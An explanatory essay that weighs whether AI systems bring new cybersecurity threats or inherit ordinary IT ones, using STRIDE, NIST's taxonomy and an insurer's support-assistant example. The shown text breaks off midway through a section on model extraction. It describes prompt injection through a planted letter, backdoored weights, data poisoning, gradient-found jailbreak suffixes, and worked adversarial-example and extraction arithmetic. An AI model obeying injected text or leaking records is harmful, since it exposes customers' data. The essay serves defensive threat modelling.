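# Do AI systems pose new cybersecurity risks, or inherit those of ordinary IT?

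## Threat models, machine-learning systems and what "new" can mean

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with attacks on systems containing a machine-learning model, such as chatbots, spam filters, fraud detectors and the vision software in cars. It does not cover the use of AI to attack other computers. All of these systems also contain web servers, databases, passwords and ordinary code, so attackers can target them by ordinary means. Some security specialists think very little risk remains once defenders have dealt with ordinary attacks, while others think there is still a whole class of attacks that older methods miss.

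If AI systems bring the same threats as other software, an organisation can extend its existing access rules, patching and supplier checks to cover them. Different threats would require tests and defences that its security team does not have, and people who understand how a model comes to behave as it does. In *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, Novack divides security staff into two camps, one convinced that there is nothing new and the other that AI needs entirely new methods. He was announcing a course that teaches a middle way and used the camps as a contrast, so few people may hold views quite so extreme.

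In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry which threats to AI agents are "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems". An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The Center's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) set aside flaws in login checks and memory handling, which agents share with other software, and asked about the risks that come from the model.

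### The vocabulary of ordinary security

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protection, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter from No Starch Press, gives the usual procedure, which is to draw the system's boundary, list what is valuable inside it, trace how data moves, and then write down what could go wrong.

Security teams try to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability, which they call the CIA triad. As Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* defines them, confidentiality means that only the intended people can see data, so one customer cannot read another's address. Integrity means that only the right people can change data and systems, and only in the right ways, so a shopper cannot edit the price of a kettle. Availability means that the system is ready when people need it, so the checkout works in the week before Christmas.

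NIST's *attack surface* glossary entry defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. The shop's attack surface includes the login form, the search box, the link to the payment company and any test page that a developer forgot to remove. A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one and need checking. The shop has one between the customer's browser and its own server. The server should calculate each order's total itself, because the customer can alter anything the browser sends. Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. For example, the code behind the search box can read the product list but has no access to the payment records.

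The STRIDE checklist is named after the initials of six types of threat. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool Threats* defines all six, and the table applies those definitions to the shop.

| Threat | Property it breaks | In an online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An attacker logs in with a customer's stolen password |
| Tampering | Integrity | An attacker changes the delivery address in a stored order |
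| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies placing an order, and the shop has no record that could settle it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A customer changes a number in the web address and sees a stranger's invoice |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests takes the checkout offline |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary customer reaches the page from which staff issue refunds |

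STRIDE classifies threats mostly by what the attacker achieves rather than how, so it easily covers attacks that nobody had seen when Microsoft devised it. If an attack on an AI system fits STRIDE well, that is therefore weak evidence that the attack is an old one.

### How developers make and use a model

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules. In machine learning, developers write a program that adjusts numbers until the output fits a collection of examples. For a spam filter the examples, known as the training data, are emails *x* with labels *y*, "spam" or "not spam". The model is a function *f* that takes an email and a long list of numbers *w*, the weights, and returns a verdict. Training is the search for weights that do the following:

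minimise, over *w*, the average of *L*( *f*(*x*; *w*), *y* )

Here *L*, the loss, measures how far a verdict is from the right label, and the average is over all the training examples. Inference means using the trained model on new input, usually with the weights fixed. A language model is trained in much the same way, except that *x* is a passage of text and *y* is the fragment that follows it. To answer a question, the model produces one fragment at a time and adds each to the passage before computing the next.

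The formula also shows where an attacker can intervene. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning divides them by stage. During training, an attacker may control some of the pairs of *x* and *y* (data poisoning), the weights or the training code. After deployment, the attacker can choose *x*. An input that someone has changed, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong is called an adversarial example, such as an email altered so that the filter passes it. Even an attacker who can only send queries and see the answers may infer facts about the weights or recover passages of training data that the model has memorised.

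Few organisations run the whole procedure themselves. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), guidance for security reviews at Microsoft, notes that training takes so much data and computing power that organisations usually adapt a large developer's model. The model arrives as a file, which an attacker can steal or replace like any other file. For organisations that do train models, the No Starch Press chapter describes a process in which engineers work with outside code libraries and data in an experimental environment, save the resulting model to a file and pass it to the live server. According to the chapter, such environments often have fewer restrictions and less monitoring than the live system, so a tampered library or dataset can enter the product along with the model.

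### How a language-model application fits together

A language model alone only turns text into more text. Developers build a product by surrounding it with other software. An interface, usually a web page or an app, takes the user's message. Application code joins that message to a prompt, which here means the developer's standing instructions about the assistant's role and limits. Many applications also search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input, so the answer can draw on material outside the training data. Tools are functions in ordinary code. When the model produces text in an agreed format, the application code recognises it as a call to a tool, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. Hosting covers the servers, network, accounts and logs that support everything else.

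The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message, the retrieved passages and the results from tools as one sequence of text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction.

It also makes trust boundaries awkward to draw. No Starch Press divides a typical application into three zones: low trust for the user's browser, medium trust for the layer that receives requests, and high trust for the databases and the model at the back. High trust means that designers can reasonably assume that the data is accurate and the processes work as intended. That assumption is sensible for a database, but the model's input comes from the user and from documents that strangers may have written, and its behaviour depends on that input. The chapter lists the model's position directly downstream of the user as a weakness.

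### An insurer's support assistant

Suppose an insurer builds an assistant to answer customers' questions. The insurer downloads an open model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use, and runs it on its own servers. The assistant can look people up in the customer database, search a store of documents (policy wordings, claim forms, letters from customers and repair firms) and send email.

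A customer logs in and asks whether the insurer has paid for a burst pipe. The application code checks the login, fetches the claim record and two passages from the document store, combines them with the prompt and the question, and sends everything to the model. The model's output contains a reply and a request to email the customer a copy, which the email tool then sends.

| Part | What it does | Kind |
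|---|---|---|
| Chat page and login | Takes messages and checks who is sending them | Ordinary software |
| Application code | Assembles the model's input and runs the tools | Ordinary software |
| Prompt | Sets out the assistant's role and limits | Text from an engineer, with an effect that depends on the model |
| Language model (the downloaded weights) | Produces replies and requests for tools | Learned |
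| Program that loads and runs the weights | Does the arithmetic of inference | Ordinary software |
| Customer database | Holds names, policies and claims | Ordinary software |
| Document store | Holds the files and an index of them | Ordinary software |
| Embedding model | Turns passages into lists of numbers so that a search can match them by meaning | Learned |
| Email tool | Sends messages from the insurer's address | Ordinary software |
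| Servers, network, accounts and logs | Host the rest | Ordinary software |

Only two of the ten parts are learned, but that count is a poor measure of the risk because the language model's output determines what the email tool sends and to whom. The tool is ordinary code with ordinary permissions, but its instructions come from a component whose behavior was learned rather than programmed.

### Three senses of "new"

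A threat to the insurer's assistant could be new in its mechanism (how the attack works), in the security property it violates, or in the remedy it calls for. People who argue about novelty often have only one of these in mind.

The clearest case for novelty is in the mechanism of attack. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems, and leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to older cybersecurity taxonomies. By that test, a thief who copies the insurer's customer records with an administrator's stolen password uses an old mechanism, even if the password belonged to the AI project. The mechanism would be new if the thief recovered the same data by querying a model that the insurer had trained on customers' letters.

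The properties at stake have changed much less. NIST groups attacks on predictive models, the kind that classify or forecast, mainly under availability, integrity and privacy. For generative models it adds misuse, which covers getting around a developer's limits on what the model will produce. Marshall and colleagues looked for "traditional parallels" to eleven threats to machine-learning systems and found them for most. They likened an input that forces a chosen misclassification to elevation of privilege, one that causes a random error to a temporary denial of service, and recovering private training data to information disclosure. A few threats fitted badly. They put a question mark after their suggested parallel for stealing a model through repeated queries, and they judged that finding out whether someone's record was in the training data is a privacy problem, not a security one.

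In its request, NIST mentions both least privilege, an established practice that some organisations already apply to agents, and newer approaches such as instruction hierarchy, in which developers train a model to give some sources of instructions priority over others. Repairs can also differ from those in ordinary software. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can correct it and issue a patch, but for contaminated training data, Marshall and colleagues advise quarantining the data and retraining the model. Defences are also less certain to hold. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, but according to NIST's taxonomy, no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and developers adopt many defences because they appear to work.

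An attack on a spam filter shows how a threat can be old in one sense and new in another. The attacker rewords a malicious email repeatedly until a version gets through. NIST classes all evasion of this kind as a violation of integrity, and evading a detector is an old aim. Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, compare inputs that force a misclassification to the evasion of intrusion detection systems and to improper input validation, a weakness with its own number in the standard catalogue. The mechanism differs, however. A typical validation flaw is a missing or incorrect check that a programmer can fix, whereas the filter's code may run exactly as intended while its weights misclassify the message. Marshall and colleagues recommend a minimum time between queries,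 a defence familiar to web developers, and training the filter on adversarial examples, which has no counterpart in the online shop. Lai and Spring call such inputs conceptually similar to the older problems but different in practice.

Two people could agree on all the facts above and still disagree about whether the spam attack is new. Much of the dispute over AI security arises because people mean different things by "new". For an organisation setting a budget, whether an attack needs a new remedy probably matters most, since a new mechanism that an old control can stop changes little about what the organisation has to buy. Part of the disagreement is also about facts, especially how often attackers target the learned parts of a system when the ordinary ones are easier to break.

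Four views recur, and some of them are compatible. The inheritance view is that AI systems face the threats of ordinary IT and that existing threat models cover them. Lai and Spring come close to this view when they call AI "a type of software system". The distinct-surface view, for which NIST's taxonomy is a main source, is that attackers can exploit learned models in ways that ordinary software does not allow. The extension view is that existing practice applies to AI but needs adapting. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found widespread agreement with this view among those who answered NIST. The agent-as-source view is that threat models must also include harm done by an AI agent that nobody has attacked. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, set out this view in its own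 answer to NIST.

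## The view that AI systems inherit the threats of ordinary IT

Lai and Spring's 2023 post for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was an early official statement of the inheritance view. They described AI as software that does "fancy data processing" and wanted its makers to follow Secure by Design, the principle that manufacturers should treat customers' security as a core business requirement throughout a product's life. Most of the work they asked for was routine. They said that programs that open model files should guard against code hidden in the files, and that AI engineers should start using identifiers from CVE, the public catalogue of disclosed software vulnerabilities. They also wanted models and their training data included in the software bill of materials, a list of a product's components.

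Official bodies still hold this view. On its web page *Artificial Intelligence*, CISA compares the security problems of AI with those of earlier software whose makers left security to the customer. In May 2026, CISA and five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" because these run on software and hardware and communicate over networks, and they advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks.

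Few people hold this view without reservations, so anyone making the strongest case for it has to draw on people who each make some exception. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 responses to NIST's request and found that respondents treated agents as categorically different from traditional software. Even the six agencies conclude that agents bring risks beyond those of traditional software.

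### The case for inheritance

Eight of the ten parts of the insurer's assistant are ordinary software. An attacker who takes over the server can edit the prompt, swap the weights or read the claims database directly. Lai and Spring apply this reasoning to inputs that force a misclassification. An attacker can also change the model's output by breaking into the underlying system, often through known but unpatched vulnerabilities. They conclude that problems specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is already secure.

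Whether that order of priorities is right depends on which route is easier for the attacker. Lai and Spring's examples were inputs that mislead cars or hide objects from security cameras, and in those cases a break-in may well be easier. An attacker who wants to mislead the insurer's assistant may only have to write a letter. In *PHANTOM-B*, a guide to threats against language models, Shostack (2026) observes that prompt injections are easy to craft. The insurer should still patch its servers, but it would be unwise to leave defending against malicious letters until last.

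The insurer also has to protect the same three properties as an online shop: confidentiality, integrity and availability. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* explains that CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of any of these three. The definition does not depend on how the attack works.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, call this an outcome-oriented perspective. On this view, a command that leaks sensitive data exploits a vulnerability whether it works by SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a program's input, or by prompt injection. The difference hardly matters to a customer whose medical details have leaked. Defining vulnerabilities by their outcome also lets a security team rank faults by the damage they do without first deciding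 what is new about AI. Many vendors seem to reason this way. Where their disclosure policies mention AI faults, Piao and colleagues found that 91% of those defined by a broken security goal were eligible for reporting, compared with 27% for jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its developer's limits).

However, the definition partly settles the argument in advance. If a fault counts as a security threat only when it breaks one of three old properties, the definition rules out threats to any new property. Piao and colleagues note that an outcome-oriented vendor might reply that only our expectations have changed. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive messages. The comparison is imperfect because a spell-checker does not write the messages.

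NVIDIA extends the case to attacks on the model itself. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model, or part of it, by querying it. NVIDIA blames applications that allow unlimited queries or return too much detail, such as the numerical scores behind each answer. It also argues that when an altered image fools a classifier, the model has worked as trained and the application has failed to detect or limit hostile queries. For leaks of training data, NVIDIA recommends monitoring queries or using differential privacy, a technique that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. It describes both as measures for the surrounding system, although developers usually apply differential privacy by changing how they train the model.

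According to NVIDIA, a model should have its own CVE entry only if it has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and if the entry would help users fix that particular model. Almost no case meets both conditions. NVIDIA makes an exception for a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) planted through poisoned training data, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that users can identify and avoid.

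This is a good argument about how to run a catalogue, but a weaker argument that the threats are old. NVIDIA says that any model with unrestricted access is open to extraction, inference of its training data, adversarial queries or poisoning, because these weaknesses are properties of machine learning as a class. People who believe that learned models have their own attack surface would agree with all of that.

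Many attacks on AI systems also have precedents. In Finch, in *Why Does AI Security Feel Familiar?*, a tester at the security firm Packetlabs pairs four attacks on agents with older ones:

- Text planted in an agent's long-term memory, which takes effect in a later conversation, resembles stored cross-site scripting, where an attacker saves code on a website and a later visitor's browser runs it.
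- A low-privilege agent that gets a high-privilege agent to act for it is exploiting a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using it on their behalf.
- Some agents check a permission at the start of a job and act on it hours later, when it may no longer be valid. Programmers know this as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.
- A series of tool calls, each of them permitted, can add up to a forbidden result, much as intruders "live off the land" by using only the legitimate tools already on a computer.

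These precedents can help testers find weaknesses and sometimes fix them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that relies on permissions granted at start-up. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, and the agent keeps using those permissions to call sensitive account functions. Checking authority on every request, as a well-built web application does, would block this attack.

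Defenders of the view also worry that treating AI as something new leads teams to neglect ordinary security. Lai and Spring think that grand discussions of AI distract from "workaday shortcomings" in its engineering, and that pressure to adopt AI will push developers into shortcuts. Shostack includes "missing security engineering" among his eight threats because adding a language model to a system magnifies the failures already there. Lawfare's *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* proposes assuming that existing vulnerability disclosure policies cover AI, but saying so explicitly for now, since people may not otherwise realise it. The worry is plausible, but a team in a hurry may skip the basics whatever it believes about AI, and none of these writers measures how often a belief in novelty leads to neglect.

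### Eight threats to the insurer's assistant

The table lists eight threats to the insurer's assistant, each with a STRIDE category, an older counterpart and a control. Most of the controls appear in the six agencies' guidance. The last column shows whether the control works as well for the assistant as it does against the older threat. The seventh row applies if the insurer has trained the model further on customers' letters.

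| Threat to the assistant | STRIDE category | Older counterpart | Standard control | Does the control carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief logs in with a customer's stolen password and asks about her claim | Spoofing | Account takeover on any website | Strong authentication, such as a second login step | Yes |
| A customer enters someone else's claim number and receives the record | Information disclosure | Changing a number in a web address | Check who owns the record on every request | Yes |
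| The downloaded model file contains code that runs when the server loads it | Elevation of privilege | A malicious email attachment | Trusted suppliers and a file format that cannot carry code | Yes |
| A script sends thousands of long questions and the assistant stalls | Denial of service | A flood of requests to a website | Rate limits | Yes |
| A customer denies asking for an email, and the insurer cannot show why the assistant sent it | Repudiation | A disputed online order | Logs that the assistant cannot alter | Partly disputed |
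| Text in a repair firm's letter leads the model to email a claim file to a stranger | Elevation of privilege | A confused deputy | Input validation and least privilege | Disputed |
| A customer's questions draw out part of another customer's letter, which the model has memorised | Information disclosure | A database that shows private records to the wrong people | Restrict the model as tightly as the letters | Disputed |
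| A backdoor in the weights changes the assistant's answers when a chosen phrase appears | Tampering | A tampered software update | Check the file's origin and digital signature | Disputed |

The first four rows are largely uncontroversial. NVIDIA says that converting the model file to a safe format removes the risk. The check on claim numbers works only if the insurer puts it in the application code. If the insurer just uses the prompt to tell the model not to discuss anyone else's claims, customers can try to persuade the model to do so anyway. Finch compares using one AI model to secure another to drying a wet towel with another wet towel, and recommends running validation and policy checks on separate, deterministic systems.

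Logs can show that the email went out and under whose login, but they are less useful for explaining why. The six agencies warn that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, and that long chains of reasoning produce large logs that investigators struggle to get useful information from. Asking the model to explain does not solve the problem either. Shostack points out that language models make up a plausible answer instead of accurately analysing their earlier work.

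The confused-deputy row is the most contested. Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable". The agencies recommend filters and input validation, but say that strong controls on inputs can only partially mitigate many common risks. Least privilege is more dependable, but it limits the damage rather than stopping the model from following the instructions in the letter.

Lai and Spring suggest protecting memorised data by restricting access to a model as tightly as access to its training data. This would work, but it would also prevent the insurer from offering customers any model trained on other customers' letters. A better option might be to keep the letters out of training and fetch them from the document store when needed, with an ownership check on each one. The insurer would then have a familiar access control problem.

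A digital signature can show that the weights come from the stated publisher and that nobody has altered them since they were signed. The check will also pass if the weights already contained a backdoor at signing. NVIDIA still thinks tracing data and verifying files is the better response to many poisoning incidents, though it treats deliberate backdoors as a possible exception to its rule about CVEs.

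### Whether the mapping proves anything

All eight threats fit into STRIDE, as almost any threat would, but the insurer cannot tell from a threat's category which control will work. For example, a clerk who takes a bribe to copy a customer's file and a thief who finds an unencrypted backup both cause information disclosure, but encrypting the backup would stop only the thief.

Specialists disagree about which STRIDE categories AI attacks belong to. Marshall and colleagues treated a forced misclassification as elevation of privilege, whereas the security company Sophos, in its own STRIDE analysis of AI systems, describes adversarial examples as tampering or information disclosure. The table above lists prompt injection under elevation of privilege. Sophos lists it under spoofing and tampering in its table, but under spoofing and information disclosure in the accompanying text. All these choices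 are defensible, so STRIDE does not settle how to classify these attacks. After mapping AI threats to STRIDE, Sophos still concludes that machine learning has "spawned new classes of threats".

STRIDE may also be better at classifying threats than at helping people discover them. Shostack, who led the design of a version of Microsoft's threat modelling tool, still applies STRIDE to whole systems that contain language models, and he sees no need to change the usual data flow diagrams. But he thinks STRIDE may miss threats that are unique to language models, so he adds a second checklist for the parts that involve them. Someone at the insurer who reads the word "tampering" might think of an altered claim record and never consider the training data, even though poisoned data is easy to classify as tampering once a colleague mentions it.

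Some entries on the newer lists, however, describe familiar threats. OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security, publishes a list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, to which Shostack gives a low score for uniqueness. He considers two of its entries, disclosure of sensitive information and leakage of the system prompt, to be cases of STRIDE's information disclosure category.

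A different objection, from an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, is that STRIDE's designers assumed deterministic software, whereas a generative model may give different results on separate trials. This variability matters more for testing systems than for classifying threats. If an attack on an ordinary login form fails ten times under identical conditions, the eleventh attempt will probably fail too, but ten failures against a language model are weaker evidence that the next attempt will fail.

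A fairer test of the inheritance view is whether the older threat's usual control also works on the new one. It works fully in four of the eight rows, and in some of the others a conventional control can prevent the worst outcome even when it cannot prevent the attack. Shostack gives the example of an expense claim containing a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve claims that broke the rules. If a language model processes the claim and there are no other controls, he expects it to approve a stay at the Ritz. A spending limit in ordinary code would reject the hotel bill regardless of the story.

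The six agencies' main example of a confused deputy also involves familiar mistakes. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. Tighter permissions and regular reviews, which require no knowledge of machine learning, would have greatly limited what the attacker could do.

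The insurer could similarly restrict its email tool to the address on file for the customer who has logged in. A dishonest repair firm's letter might still influence the model, but the tool could not send the claim file to a stranger. The reply on the customer's screen could still contain a fraudster's phone number, though. And if the insurer built a second assistant for staff who write to repair firms and solicitors, that assistant would need permission to email outsiders, which an attacker could exploit.

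Defenders of the inheritance view can also point out that ordinary software has never had a guaranteed defence either. Piao and colleagues cite research suggesting that modern computers, as well as neural networks and language models, are too complex to secure completely. But fixing the claim-number check closes that hole for every customer and every claim number, while a filter for malicious letters may stop one wording and miss the next. Shostack describes the best available defences for language models as "probabilistic, rather than reliable". For the disputed rows, then, the inheritance view gives the insurer a sensible way to limit the damage, but not a dependable way to prevent the attack.

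### What supporters do not claim

This view does not imply that AI systems are secure. Lai and Spring think that AI engineers have avoided standard security practices for too long. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Finch argues that old vulnerabilities have returned in systems that existing controls are not equipped to handle. He recommends giving agents no more autonomy than they need and testing them as one would test for a malicious employee.

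Supporters of this view accept that security teams still have things to learn about AI. The Shostack + Friends Blog recommends the same four questions for a web application and a downloaded model: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? To answer the second question fully, someone at the insurer has to know that a letter from a repair firm can affect what the model does. Lai and Spring accept that some security practices will need additions for AI, and they cite data management as an area where it differs from other software, but they advise applying the existing practices first.

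## The view that learned models add attack surfaces of their own

Supporters of this view point out that a model learns its behaviour from examples rather than written rules. During training it picks up any pattern that lowers the loss, including patterns that no person would accept as a reason for a decision. An attacker who finds such a pattern can exploit it even when every line of code is correct.

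The insurer's engineers then have no faulty line of code to patch, and they could read every weight in their language model without finding one that was wrong. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, note that organisations can often audit open-source code but may have no comparable way to find a vulnerability in a model's weights. They also cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of behaving in some unwanted way, a prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Training that only makes the behaviour rarer therefore leaves the model open to attack. The result doesn't establish how hard that prompt is to find, and Vassilev and colleagues still see value in hostile testing before release, because it can raise the effort required beyond what most attackers will spend.

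Microsoft was giving its security reviewers similar advice in 2019. Marshall and colleagues called the threats "net-new" and wanted reviewers to draw trust boundaries differently. An online shop normally trusts its own database, but they told teams to assume that attackers had already compromised both the training data and its supplier. They also wanted reviewers to ask how a team would notice if a model's outputs were wrong but no error appeared. This is harder than noticing a broken checkout, which soon produces error logs and complaints, because a misled model's answer looks like any other.

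Writing before ChatGPT was released, they judged that it was still easier to compromise the software beneath a model than to attack the model directly.

### The attack classes in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues consider the attacker's aim, what the attacker controls and how much the attacker knows about the system, as well as the stage at which an attack happens. The table groups their main classes of attack by what the attacker controls.

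| Attack class | What the attacker controls | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The input to a trained model | A wrong output, by means of an adversarial example |
| Energy-latency attack | Queries to the model | Slower service for everyone else |
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | A worse model, errors on chosen cases or a backdoor |
| Model poisoning | The weights | Much the same, through an altered model |
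| Model extraction | Queries to the model | Knowledge of its design or weights |
| Reconstruction, membership inference and property inference | Queries to the model | Facts about the training data |
| Direct prompting | The attacker's own messages to a language model | Output that the developer tried to block, or the developer's private prompt |
| Indirect prompt injection | Documents or web pages that enter the model's input | Influence over what the model does for somebody else |

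Although their taxonomy is cited in support of this view, Vassilev and colleagues also say that AI, being software, inherits many weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain. They compare the mixing of data and instructions in a language model's input to the decades-old flaw behind SQL injection. They argue that defenders need knowledge of both conventional and AI-specific security. They also counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against learned models between 2021 and July 2024, though that figure measures researchers' interest rather than criminals'.

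Evasion and model extraction are the clearest test of whether learned models add attack surfaces of their own, because the attacker does not have to break into anything. An ordinary customer's access may be enough for either attack.

### Adversarial examples

Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights *w* to lower the loss *L*. To build an adversarial example, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input *x* to raise the loss:

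maximise, over *δ*, *L*( *f*(*x* + *δ*; *w*), *y* ), with no feature of *x* changing by more than *ε*

Here *δ* (delta) is the change to the input, and *ε* (epsilon) is a limit small enough that a person would not notice or care about the change. Some researchers instead limit the number of altered features or the overall size of the change. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer can lower the loss for that answer rather than raising it for the right one.

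Suppose the insurer also has a simple model for detecting doctored claim photographs. It divides each photograph into 1,000 patches and measures how far the brightness of each patch differs from that of a typical photograph, on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white. It multiplies each difference by a weight of either 0.2 or −0.2 and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the photograph goes to an investigator.

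Suppose a forger's photograph scores +1.0. The forger darkens each patch that has a positive weight by 0.01, a hundredth of the brightness range, and lightens each patch that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so changing a thousand patches lowers it by 2.0, to −1.0, and the photograph passes. In general, the score falls by *ε* (the change to each patch) times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which here gives 0.01 × 200 = 2.0.

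The insurer's own tests would probably have missed this. If every patch shifts by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.06. A tester who added random graininess to a thousand photographs would therefore find the model very reliable. The attack is also weaker when the model has fewer features. With ten patches instead of a thousand, the forger's shifts would lower the score by just 0.02.

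The model is vulnerable because it adds up many faint clues. A score of +1.0 from 1,000 patches means that each patch contributes 0.001 on average, which corresponds to a brightness difference of 0.005. The forger can shift each patch by twice that. No single weight explains the fall in the score, since each contributes 0.002 to it, and halving all the weights would not help because it would halve the original score as well. To resist the forger, a model would have to ignore clues this faint, and if the clues were genuine it would then catch fewer forgeries. Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off of this kind, between robustness and accuracy, as inherent in the known defences.

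A neural network does not have a single weight for each input feature, but its training software can calculate the gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each feature. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every feature by *ε* in whichever direction raises the loss, as the forger did. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps and pulls the input back within the limit after each one.

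Attacks on learned models date back to at least 2004, when two research teams showed that people could fool the linear models in spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy's and Biggio's teams independently used gradients to find adversarial examples, and Szegedy's team showed that they worked on the neural networks that classify images. Later researchers used physical objects, printing spectacle frames that misled face recognition and putting black and white stickers on road signs to defeat sign detectors. Others altered a recording so that it sounded almost the same but a speech recogniser transcribed it as any text they chose.

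The forger needed the weights, which would be easy to get if the insurer had downloaded its photo checker from a public site. Without them, he could still send altered photographs and watch the results. Vassilev and colleagues say recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. He could also train a substitute model and submit photographs that fool it, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. A minimum delay between queries would not stop that because, as Marshall and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker who prepares offline may leave no trace in the traffic.

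Transfer also matters for the insurer's support assistant. Researchers have used gradients to search for strings of text that make a language model begin its reply with "Sure" when it would normally refuse. Some strings found on open models also work on closed commercial ones.

Text and software are nevertheless harder to alter than photographs. An attacker can't change a word by 0.01, as they could a pixel value, and an altered virus still has to run. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network-security models in which methods designed for images produced examples that could not exist as real traffic. Evading a malware scanner is therefore harder than the arithmetic for the forged photograph suggests.

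### How well the defences hold

Researchers have proposed many defences against evasion, and others have broken most of them. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues later defeated thirteen more defences by designing a separate attack for each one. The designers of these defences had often tested them only against known attacks, and such tests poorly predict what an attacker will do after studying the defence.

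Vassilev and colleagues name three approaches that have proved more resilient. In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples during training and add them to the training data with the correct labels. This takes a lot of computation and usually loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common result. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour, but it scales badly to large networks.

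The last two can give guarantees against changes up to a stated size. In the insurer's photo checker, for example, a photograph that scores +1.0 will keep a positive score as long as every patch changes by less than 0.005 (1.0 divided by 200). This guarantee is exact, but it doesn't cover a forger who changes each patch by 0.01 or crops the picture.

In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still considered designing models that both resist evasion and stay accurate an open problem. They also judged current language models highly vulnerable to hostile prompts. Researchers have attacked images and text at the same time, so combining the two in one model does not solve the problem.

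By 2026, some developers were reporting good results from filters that are themselves learned models. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic described its system for blocking attempts to copy its Claude models as about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons, and put the new system's false positive rate at less than 0.1%. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the evidence comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold. A filter can be very useful despite these limits, but earlier defences also had this kind of evidence behind them before someone broke them.

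### Evasion and antivirus software

People who hold the inheritance view can reply that malware authors have always altered their programs until antivirus software stopped recognising them. They can add that antivirus software has the same patching problem as models. A list of virus signatures that lacks a new virus contains no faulty line of code, and antivirus companies have never been able to patch that problem away. They send out new signatures every day and expect to miss some viruses. On this account, the lack of anything to patch distinguishes models from login forms but not from older security filters.

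This is a significant concession, and it has some support in practice. In one study, attackers evading a phishing detector cropped, masked or blurred their images instead of calculating anything.

Two differences remain. A forger who has the model's weights can calculate a successful change in advance, while a malware author mostly proceeds by trial and error. The second difference, which probably matters more, is that evasion now affects more kinds of software. Until recently it was mainly a problem for filters, which are built to recognise hostile material. An attacker could not "evade" the code that adds up an order in an online shop. But once a company uses a learned model to read road signs, recognise a face at a door or estimate the damage to a car, attackers can try to evade that model too.

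Ordinary controls can still limit the harm. The insurer could send every claim above a certain amount to an investigator, whatever the photo checker's score. A car's designers have fewer options, because the vision system makes judgements that no simple rule can make. A stored map of speed limits would catch some misread signs, but not misread temporary signs at roadworks.

### Copying a model through its answers

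Model extraction works because every answer a model gives reveals something about its weights. Suppose the insurer keeps its photo checker private but shows customers the score. The forger submits an image that matches the typical photograph except in one patch, which differs by 1. The score is then the weight for that patch. After 1,000 such images, one for each patch, he has all 1,000 weights and can work out exactly how to alter his real photograph.

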